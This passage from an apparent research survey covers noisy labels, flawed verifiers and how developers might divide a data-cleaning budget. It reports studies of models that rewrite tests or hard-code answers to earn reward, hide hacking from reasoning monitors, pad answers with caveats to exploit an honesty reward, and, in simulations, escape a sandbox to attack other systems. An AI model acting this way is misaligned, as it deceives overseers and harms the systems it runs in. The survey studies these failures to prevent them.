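The most explicit dataset did less than a third as much damage as the medical advice. These figures come from one training run per model and dataset, so the exact order could change, but the gap is large. The researchers suggest that the damage depends on how close the training task is to a broadly harmful character in the model's internal representation.

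The training method also affects how much misalignment results. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On the same insecure code, LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were trained. Within LoRA, the smallest matrices gave the most misalignment, 10.4% compared with 1.3% for the largest. Drake and Eberstadt infer that a model trained with little capacity reuses the harmful character as a shortcut, while one trained with more capacity can learn the narrow task without it. They found no such pattern in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

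Another of their experiments complicates the persona explanation. They pushed a smaller model away from the harmful character while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% when it should have fallen, and it rose in all three training runs. They think training overcompensated for the push. The character seems to be involved, but suppressing it during training does not reliably prevent misalignment.

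Model choice and training length also matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed clear misalignment in both of their training runs. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level by step 8 of 40 without behaving measurably worse.

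Skill and conduct therefore change at different points in training, much as they change at different noise rates. The narrow habit appears before the broad change, so a short run on bad data may do harm only in the trained domain. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early for this reason. In two of the seven misaligned runs, though, the model had learned only 75% and 87% of the task by the last safe checkpoint.

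Comparing percentages from different studies is therefore risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, the model, the training setup, the judge and the scoring thresholds. A model that has simply become less capable can also look misaligned. Differences within one study are more trustworthy because most of these factors stay the same.

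### When labels from a weaker model helped

In one experiment, labels from a weaker model seemed to improve the result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model on its own outputs, often after selecting those that agree with each other or that the model is most confident about. Africa and Mani first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to game its tasks, for example by writing code that handles only the known test cases. They then trained it on its own selected outputs and measured how much the cheating declined.

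In some runs, they replaced a share of these outputs with answers from another model. The table gives the change in the rate of cheating, averaged over five selection methods:

| Source of the replacement answers | 0% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | −19.5 | −27.8 | −39.0 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | −24.9 | −11.7 | −2.4 |

Training on more answers from the weaker model reduced cheating, but training on more from the stronger model nearly erased the benefit. Africa and Mani suggest that answers from a similar model may suit the trained model better, or that the weaker model's answers were more varied.

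This single supplementary test, on one model and one behavior, is too little evidence for preferring weak labels. The two figures for 0% should be identical, since nothing was replaced, but they differ by 5.4 points. The largest reduction, 39 points, is impossible if the cheating rate started at 22.78%, the figure given in the appendix. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether the weaker labeler was the instruction-tuned model or the base model.

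The replacements also may not have added noise. The original outputs came from a model trained to cheat, so answers from an ordinary model may have been better examples of the behavior the experiment measured, whatever their general quality. But then the larger model's answers should have helped too. At most, the experiment suggests that a labeler's overall ability may be a poor guide to how its labels affect a particular behavior.

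### When 1.2% is enough

A few bad examples can also cause damage at a later stage of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers could always tell which it had done by checking the answer against the original puzzle.

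They collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is a common way to filter training data, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and those attempts passed too. They made up 1.2% of the examples, or about 190. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data, then trained them with GRPO on new puzzles, using the corruptible test as the reward. The table shows five of the models and how often they cheated at the end:

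| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not learn to cheat | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to cheat | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to cheat | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to cheat | Near zero |

Right after fine-tuning, they all still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. But the examples had made an exploit just common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen, since it always earns reward. This fits Egashira and colleagues' result that a trigger's starting frequency can determine whether training collapses. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by overriding the test. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat without any examples instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

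Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on datasets in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples showed cheating. They kept each dataset at 2,000 examples so that its size would not affect the comparison. Cheating started earlier when the share was higher. A higher share also raised the final cheating rate in the two Qwen models, while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every share.

The Llama result suggests that the share of cheating examples matters more than their number. With about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, the model's cheating rate stayed under 20%, but with 100 among 2,000 it reached about 80%. The larger dataset also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may have made cheating less advantageous during reinforcement learning.

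The cheating spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's apparently successful solutions that were cheats rose from 3% before training to 38% after. On these problems, the model hard-coded the expected answers instead of changing the tests.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. No other remedy they tried did better. To find the cheating examples, they had to run an exact check of every example against the original puzzle, because the test used to select the data could not distinguish solutions from cheats.

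## Errors found in real training data and verifiers

Unlike Khalifa and colleagues, developers rarely have an exact check for every answer. Most estimates of real error rates therefore come from audits, in which researchers compare a sample of labels or verdicts with more careful judgments. Experiments usually add the same amount of noise to every behavior, but audits show that real errors are spread much less evenly.

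### Answer checkers and code tests

Rule-based answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86–93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of right answers. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right, and most of these differed from the key only in language, format or notation.

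How often a math checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. One checker also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

Answer keys also contain errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of the database queries in one sample. But a wrong key does not always produce a wrong reward. In one training method, the model's most common answer serves as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key and so were still correctly marked wrong.

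Test suites for code mostly err in the other direction, since a wrong program can pass a few tests. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. The share of wrong responses that pass could be much lower, because that figure counts every task where the attacker found even one. Of the tests that language models wrote, 61.9% had the opposite defect and rejected the reference repair.

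A formal proof checker can reward a proof of the wrong statement. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

### Model judges and preference labels

Language models and reward models err both ways. The table shows three verifiers from Gupta and Joshi's survey, with J calculated from their error rates:

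| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The last two have similar J values but would suit different behaviors. If 1% of responses are right at the start, the large-group formula for random errors gives 37% of the clean learning speed with the reward model and 11% with the language model. If 90% are right, the two speeds are about equal. The reward model's false-positive rate may be higher in practice, though, because the researchers measured it on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes.

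Models can exploit some of these false positives. A single symbol or a generic opening phrase produced false positives in older judges, on average 80.6% of the time for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate, nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

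Preference labels are harder to audit because they have no answer key and annotators often overlook their own errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find likely errors. They had a language model label the pairs in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons, and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label.

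Labels near the top of the ranking mostly matched human preferences, while those near the bottom often did not. The researchers automatically reversed labels where the reward model strongly favored the rejected response. They had people label pairs from the edge of that group, then trained a new reward model on the improved data and repeated the process. With people labeling only 6–7% of pairs, the labels became about as accurate as those from full human labeling. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on human labels for every pair. This may be because the method avoided errors in the human labels, or because it selected clearer pairs.

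### Errors concentrate and drift

Xu and colleagues found that most of the language model's mistakes were in pairs that were hard to label. The difference between hard and easy cases can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier that judged answers without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

An average false-negative rate can hide a high rate on hard problems, because hard problems produce few right responses. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 10 of 100 hard ones. At the false-negative rates above, the verifier would reject about 0.5 of the 90 right responses to easy problems and 4.9 of the 10 to hard ones. Its overall false-negative rate would be only 5.4%, although it would reject nearly half of the right responses to hard problems.

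Audits can miss the same errors that verifiers miss. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of an automated monitor for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). The monitor caught about 90% of the test hacks often enough to rate them as a severe issue. In one that it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. If the auditor and the verifier accept the same wrong answers, the audit will underestimate the error rate most for behaviors that are hard to judge.

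Error rates can also change as the model improves. The verifier without a key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. If it also rejected 10% of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

The number of undeserved rewards could fall at the same time. If the weaker model gets 80 of 100 answers wrong, about 26 of those wrong answers earn reward. If the stronger model gets 20 wrong, about 17 do. A developer who counted only undeserved rewards would think the supervision had improved, although the verifier barely distinguished the stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones.

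That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, but other studies in the survey found that rewards became less accurate during training. One used a weak judge to score medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of criteria wrongly marked as met, among those newly marked as met, grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In a run that used the model's majority answers as answer keys, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

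### When more noise looks like fragility

A behavior that receives more errors can look fragile even if it tolerates noise as well as any other. Science may be an example. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models kept their gains in both science and mathematics with up to 70% wrong answer keys, so there is little sign that science is more fragile. But rule-based checkers reject 42–65% of right answers in science, compared with 7–14% in mathematics. A developer training a model on both would probably see slower progress in science and might attribute this to the subject rather than to the checker's errors.

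A behavior can both receive more faulty supervision and be more easily damaged by it. On hard problems, for example, verifiers make more mistakes, and the model's learning is more sensitive to false positives because it rarely solves these problems at first. Researchers cannot separate these two causes by observing a single training run.

Training the same model again on the same prompts, but with corrected labels, would show how much damage the errors did. For example, when researchers corrected a math checker's naturally occurring false negatives, the final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Without a matching pair of runs on another subject, this doesn't show whether mathematics is unusually sensitive to such errors.

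### A misplaced penalty at Google

Developers often avoid rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning, because a model penalized for admitting a bad intention may learn to hide it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning too.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

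If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These numbers are rough because they combine different measures, but they suggest that the change in wording made any improvement in conduct look much larger than it was.

A hack could escape the penalty if the model didn't mention it, much as a lie could in Cundy and Gleave's experiments if the labelers missed it. Staying silent is also easy on almost any task, so the model could exploit the error.

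Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reward did not depend on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without a reward that depends on the reasoning. The two runs also can't show how often the penalty could apply to the reasoning before the model became less open.

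### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Anthropic made a similar mistake while training production models. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

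The 8% measures exposure, not a noise rate, because exposing the reasoning does no harm unless it changes the reward. Readers debated this on the AI Alignment Forum in response to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). One reader thought the reasoning was irrelevant on such tasks because the reward should depend only on whether the model had finished the job. Another replied that a reward model would naturally mark down a response that stated an intention to cheat. Anthropic reported that preference models received the reasoning in some cases, which gives the second reader some support.

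Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. In one test of completing a side task secretly, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and the two most recent predecessors had the same error in their training, so comparing the models cannot isolate the error's effect.

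*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. Redwood points to an earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. It argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the later error. A sample that size would include at least one affected input 99.98% of the time at a rate of 8%, but only about 1% of the time at 0.01%. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in some responses to see whether the reward changes.

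Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models appear to reason less openly than OpenAI's. Redwood's tentative explanation is that training on final outputs also affects the reasoning, because the models do not clearly separate the two.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the process Redwood criticized, though it does not mention the criticism. Anthropic traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, starting in April. An environment consists of a task and the code that scores it. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

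One of the faulty rewards was meant to encourage honesty, but Mythos Preview kept earning it by adding large numbers of disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic noticed this and other signs of reward hacking in February, then discarded three days of training and changed the environments. This shows that a production model can exploit an honesty reward. It doesn't show that honesty is more fragile than other behaviors, because Anthropic did not report how other behaviors changed under equally faulty rewards.

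Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment, and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model misbehaved less, so the flawed environments were probably the cause. But all 80 environments were exploitable, so the experiment does not show how many a normal training mix could contain before the model's behavior got worse.

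## How to divide a data-quality budget among behaviors

Anthropic reinstated its flagged environments only after repairing them. A developer with less time or money has to leave some errors in place. Which errors it fixes matters because the same number of corrections can rescue one behavior and make no difference to another.

### Where the next check helps most

Suppose a developer trains several behaviors, each with its own set of labels. For one of them, N is the number of labels and e₀ is the fraction that are wrong. A reviewer picks labels at random and corrects any errors. After n checks, the noise rate is on average

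e = e₀ × (1 − n/N)

The loss L(e) is the share of the gain from clean training that is missing at noise rate e. It is 0 if the model learns the behavior as well as it would from clean labels, and 1 if training does not improve the behavior at all. Each behavior has a weight w for how much its failure would matter, and a cost c per check. The developer wants to minimize the sum of w × L(e) over all behaviors within a fixed budget.

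A random check finds an error with probability e₀, and correcting that error lowers the noise rate by 1/N. The weighted benefit per unit of cost is therefore

w × L′(e) × e₀ / (N × c)

where L′(e) is the slope of the loss curve at the current noise rate. If this quantity is higher for one behavior than for another, moving a little money to the first lowers the total loss. At the best division it must therefore be equal for all behaviors that receive some checks but not a complete review.

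Fragility affects this formula only through the slope at the current noise rate. Even the most fragile behavior may need no checks if its labels are already clean enough, while a less fragile one with very noisy labels may need many.

For example, take two behaviors with equal weights and costs. Each has 10,000 labels, of which 15% are wrong, and the developer can afford 8,000 checks in total. The loss curves are invented and have a logistic shape:

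L(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − m)/2))

Both e and m are in percentage points. The midpoint m, where half of the gain is lost, is 10% for the fragile behavior and 40% for the robust one. The 2 in the formula sets how sharply loss rises around the midpoint, from 0.12 at 4 points below it to 0.88 at 4 points above it.

At 15% noise, the robust behavior's loss is only about 0.000004, so checking its labels would gain almost nothing. The fragile behavior's loss is 0.92 with no checks. An even split lowers its noise rate to 9% and its loss to 0.38, but wastes the half of the budget that goes to the robust behavior. Using all 8,000 checks on the fragile behavior lowers its noise rate to 3% and its loss to 0.03.

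### When partial cleaning is wasted

The result changes if the fragile behavior starts with 30% wrong labels:

| Checks on the fragile behavior | Loss, starting at 15% noise | Loss, starting at 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 6,000 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 8,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Reducing label errors from 30% to 20% takes about 3,300 checks and lowers the loss only from 1.00 to 0.99. A developer who stopped there might conclude that the labels were not the problem, although another 4,700 checks would recover most of the behavior.

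The rule of equal benefits can also give the wrong division here. Suppose two behaviors both have the fragile curve and start at 30% noise. Splitting the 8,000 checks evenly satisfies the rule, because the next check would help either behavior by the same amount. But this is the worst possible division. It leaves each behavior at 18% noise, with a combined loss of 1.96, while using all the checks on one behavior gives a combined loss of 1.12.

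The rule is reliable only if each further check helps less than the one before. On the logistic curve, this holds below the midpoint. Above it, each correction makes the next one more valuable. A developer who suspects a threshold should therefore compare complete plans, including plans that spend nothing on some behaviors.

When a behavior degrades gradually as noise increases, even a partial cleanup should bring a proportionate benefit. In mathematics, for example, the loss that Zhu and Kang measured grew steadily with the share of wrong answer keys.

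### Choosing which labels to check

The chance that a random check finds an error is the noise rate. A reviewer who knows where to look finds more errors for the same money. For that reviewer, the formula for the benefit of a check uses the share of checks that find an error instead of e₀.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be for classifiers. For each training example, the method identifies the network weights that the example would change most. It flags the example if this pattern would fit better under another class's label. On a set of small photographs, 40.2% of which people had mislabeled, the method flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct.

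By these figures, a reviewer with 10,000 such labels would check about 2,980 flagged ones and lower the noise rate from 40% to 11%. The same number of random checks would lower it only to 28%. When Li and colleagues deleted the flagged examples and retrained, test accuracy rose by an average of 11.6 points across 22 image settings. Deleting the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. The method needs a fixed set of classes, so it does not apply directly to free-form answers or rewards.

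Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for reinforcement learning in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on math problems, treating each model's own most common answer to a problem as the correct one. Many of these answers were wrong, and training on them alone eventually collapsed. They then obtained true answers for 20% of the problems and compared several ways of choosing those problems.

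Their criterion for a valuable check is how much the true answer would change the training signal. They compute each response's advantage with the true key and with the majority key, then take the distance between the two lists of advantages:

gap = √( sum of (A − Ã)² over the responses in the group )

Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If none of the other three is right, the gap is 2.8, and using the true key would prevent a misleading update but give the model nothing to learn from. The gap rises to 4.9 if one of the three is right and to 5.7 if all three are. When the majority answer is already correct, the gap is zero and the check is wasted.

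Computing the gap requires the true answer, so in practice the researchers trained a small classifier to predict it. Their full method, CARE, buys answers where the predicted gap is large, keeps the majority answers that look most reliable and discards the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks:

| True answers for | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
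| (Untrained model) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| No problems | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| A random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| The 20% with the largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

A random 20% was no better than no true answers at all, and those runs still collapsed. Choosing problems by how uncertain the model seemed did not prevent collapse either. CARE largely avoided it and kept 95% of the gain from clean training in the largest model. (The paper defines success by a run's best checkpoint, so the scores probably understate how badly the collapsing runs ended.)

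Targeting explains only part of CARE's advantage. Choosing problems by their true gap, while keeping the majority answers for all the others, helped the two larger models by 3 to 4 points over random choice but did not help the smallest. CARE did better still, even though it had to predict the gap, likely in part because it also discarded doubtful problems. Even the runs with randomly chosen true answers improved when Wang and colleagues trained on those answers alone.

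A developer who can check only a third of a dataset might therefore do better to train on that third and drop the rest, depending on the type of error. If the errors are random flips, the sample-size formula implies that 10,000 labels with 20% noise are about as useful as 3,600 clean ones, so dropping two thirds of the data would gain nothing. But Wang and colleagues' wrong keys were the model's own common mistakes, which more data does not average out.

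### Errors that are easy to find but not worth fixing

Errors are also concentrated in a few weak test suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* would remove about half of the predicted false rewards. Repairing 18 at random would remove about 7%.

Models trained with far more tests per task did hardly better on new problems, so the repair gained little. The loss curve was nearly flat, which made even very cheap corrections a poor use of the budget. The better tests did make the training reward more accurate, which helps a developer who uses it to track progress.

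Zhu and Kang's hand-corrected database queries are the opposite case. The work was labor-intensive because one researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, but it raised accuracy by about one to two points per 100 examples reviewed.

Automated repairs can be cheaper. Gupta and Joshi describe a repair loop by Rajan that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60. They also report on TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck answers only when a rule-based math checker rejects them. Rechecking accepted answers would add little, because such checkers almost never accept wrong ones. TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%. A different combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. This comparison is rough because the results come from different experiments.

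Error counts alone don't show which corrections help, since bad examples can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

A developer can use an accurate but expensive verifier for some of the training steps instead of correcting labels before training. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by alternating between a flawed verifier and a perfect one.

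Where training plateaued with the flawed verifier alone, using the perfect verifier every 10 steps was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. In the run that collapsed, the same schedule only slightly slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse took the perfect verifier every 2 steps. Over 500 steps with 256 responses each, the 2-step schedule needs 64,000 trusted verdicts, compared with 12,800 for the 10-step schedule.

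Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier accepted every response and the model was learning only from the perfect verifier. If a developer went back to using only the flawed verifier, the model would still trigger that verifier's errors.

This is another case of partial cleaning near a threshold. Trusted verdicts on a tenth of the steps did little for the collapsing run, but verdicts on half of them rescued it. When the trigger is known, fixing the verifier is probably cheaper. *AdvJudge-Zero*, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, searched for short texts that made an AI judge accept anything, then retrained the judge to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. One round was not enough to make the judges safe, however, because a new search found texts that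 the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Correcting the reward instead of the labels

If a verifier makes random errors at known rates, a developer can adjust its rewards without finding any individual error. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two such corrections. The backward correction, which El Mansouri and colleagues also use, replaces each reward r with

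(r − FP) / J

where FP is the false-positive rate. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. A right response earns reward 90% of the time and now averages 1. A wrong response earns it 20% of the time and averages 0, just as with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. This can be enough because subtracting 1 − FN, the average reward of a right response, from every reward makes right responses average 0 and wrong ones average −J. Training then still moves the model away from wrong responses at any false-positive rate that keeps J positive. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

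Cai and colleagues estimated the rule-based checker's false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small model. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues' correction produced larger gains with reward models. It helped most on grade-school math, where it raised a small Llama model's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. For programming, they used a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones, and the correction raised two language models' scores by only 0.1 and 1.5 points. Some of the apparent benefit may depend on the training setup, since Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, raised the uncorrected score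 by about 6 points in a short test. El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction still helped with clipping enabled.

Estimating the error rates also takes trusted labels, and a poor verifier needs the most. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the estimate of J is within a relative error δ, with probability 1 − η, if the developer has at least

2 / (δ² × J²) × ln(4/η)

labeled right responses and as many wrong ones. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, this gives about 1,800 of each when J is 0.7, and about 15,600 of each for the programming reward model, whose J is 0.24. The bound is cautious, and fewer labels may be enough in practice. Still, a developer with 31,000 trusted labels might do better to train on them directly.

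No correction of this form can repair a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, the right answer never earns reward and the wrong answer that matches the key always does. Both corrections adjust all rewards in the same way, so training still favors the wrong answer. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's math keys even though it used the true noise rate. It also failed on real errors in database queries. The corrected runs scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below clean training, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 for ordinary GRPO, and one large model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

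### Whether to remove false positives first

Developers can often trade one type of error for the other, for example by making a judge stricter. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers disagree about how to make this trade. Plesner and colleagues recommend high precision, so that nearly all rewarded responses are right. Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J instead of precision alone.

The argument for precision is that a false negative only withholds a reward, while a false positive reinforces a mistake. The arithmetic and lie-detector experiments both showed this asymmetry.

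The argument for J is that a verifier can easily raise its precision by rejecting almost everything. It then makes few false positives, but it leaves the model little to learn from. The missing rewards may also be concentrated on hard problems, where right answers are already rare.

For random errors, the better choice depends on how often the model is right. Compare a strict verifier, with 1% false positives and 60% false negatives, and a lenient one, with 20% and 5%. The strict verifier always has higher precision, while the lenient one has a higher J (0.75 compared with 0.39). The large-group formula from El Mansouri and colleagues gives these learning speeds, as a share of the speed with clean rewards:

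| Share of responses that are right | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 48% | 76% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |

Precision is therefore a better guide than J while a behavior is rare, but J is better once the behavior is common. A developer could start with a strict verifier and relax it as the model improves, though this schedule is an inference from the formula.

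Exploitable errors are different because J can be high at the start and collapse later. The evidence favors removing those false positives first, whatever the effect on J. An imprecise verifier can still be useful, however. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liao and colleagues in which only 25–39% of the answers a verifier accepted were right. Using its verdicts to adjust the weights in a majority vote improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas using them as a strict filter made training worse.

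### From pilot runs to a budget

A developer can turn these results into a procedure, although experiments support only some of its steps.

The first step is to measure errors on responses from the current model. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, with their uncertainty, at the start and end of training, because a verifier's accuracy can change as the model does. Estimating a rate near 10% to within about 3 points takes roughly 400 responses, and the two rates need separate samples, one of right responses and one of wrong ones. Zhu and Kang found no errors in a sample of 100 but calculated that the true rate could still be 3%.

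Next, the developer looks for wrong responses that earn reward and share a feature. Egashira and colleagues estimated the frequency and conditional advantage of their trigger phrases from 10,240 responses by the untrained model, 16 for each of 640 problems. Experiments support this step only for arithmetic and short programs. The developer needs to fix common shortcuts before estimating any loss curves, because a curve measured with random errors is a poor guide to the effect of an error that the model can exploit.

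Pilot runs can then estimate each behavior's loss curve. The easiest method is to add more noise to the existing data, but the pilot also needs some clean data, because added noise alone can mislead. In the invented example, raising the noise from 15% to 25% would barely change either behavior, since the robust one is far below its threshold and the fragile one has already failed.

One way to plot a curve of performance against noise rate is to correct every error in a small subset, then put some of the real errors back. If 90 of 600 labels are wrong, restoring 0, 30, 60 or 90 of them gives noise rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%, with the same types of errors as the full dataset. Three repetitions at each rate would take 12 training runs per behavior. Zhu and Kang tested the two ends of such a curve when they compared the original and corrected database queries, but the points between them and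 the use of the curve to set a budget are inferences. A small subset also has less surplus data to offset errors, so the pilot will probably make the behavior look more fragile than it would be with the full dataset.

With a curve for each behavior, the developer can calculate the total loss for every reasonable division of the checks and choose the division with the lowest total. The calculation is simple, but the surveyed experiments don't show that curves from small pilots predict the results of full training well enough to rely on.

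The estimates will be uncertain, which is a reason to clean beyond the apparent threshold. In the example that starts at 15% noise, 6,000 checks lower the fragile behavior's loss to 0.12 if its midpoint is 10%, as estimated, but only to 0.38 if the midpoint is 7%. Another 2,000 checks lower the loss by a further 0.09 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. This protection matters more when the failure is more serious, but no experiment has established how large the margin should be.

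Behaviors whose failure is hard to see need extra margin too, because the developer may not notice the damage in time to repair it. Pilots for these behaviors have to include prompts that resemble the training data, since such prompts exposed the hidden misalignment in models trained on insecure code. The pilots may also have to continue into later stages of training, because the models fine-tuned on a few cheating examples in the number puzzles began to cheat often only during reinforcement learning.
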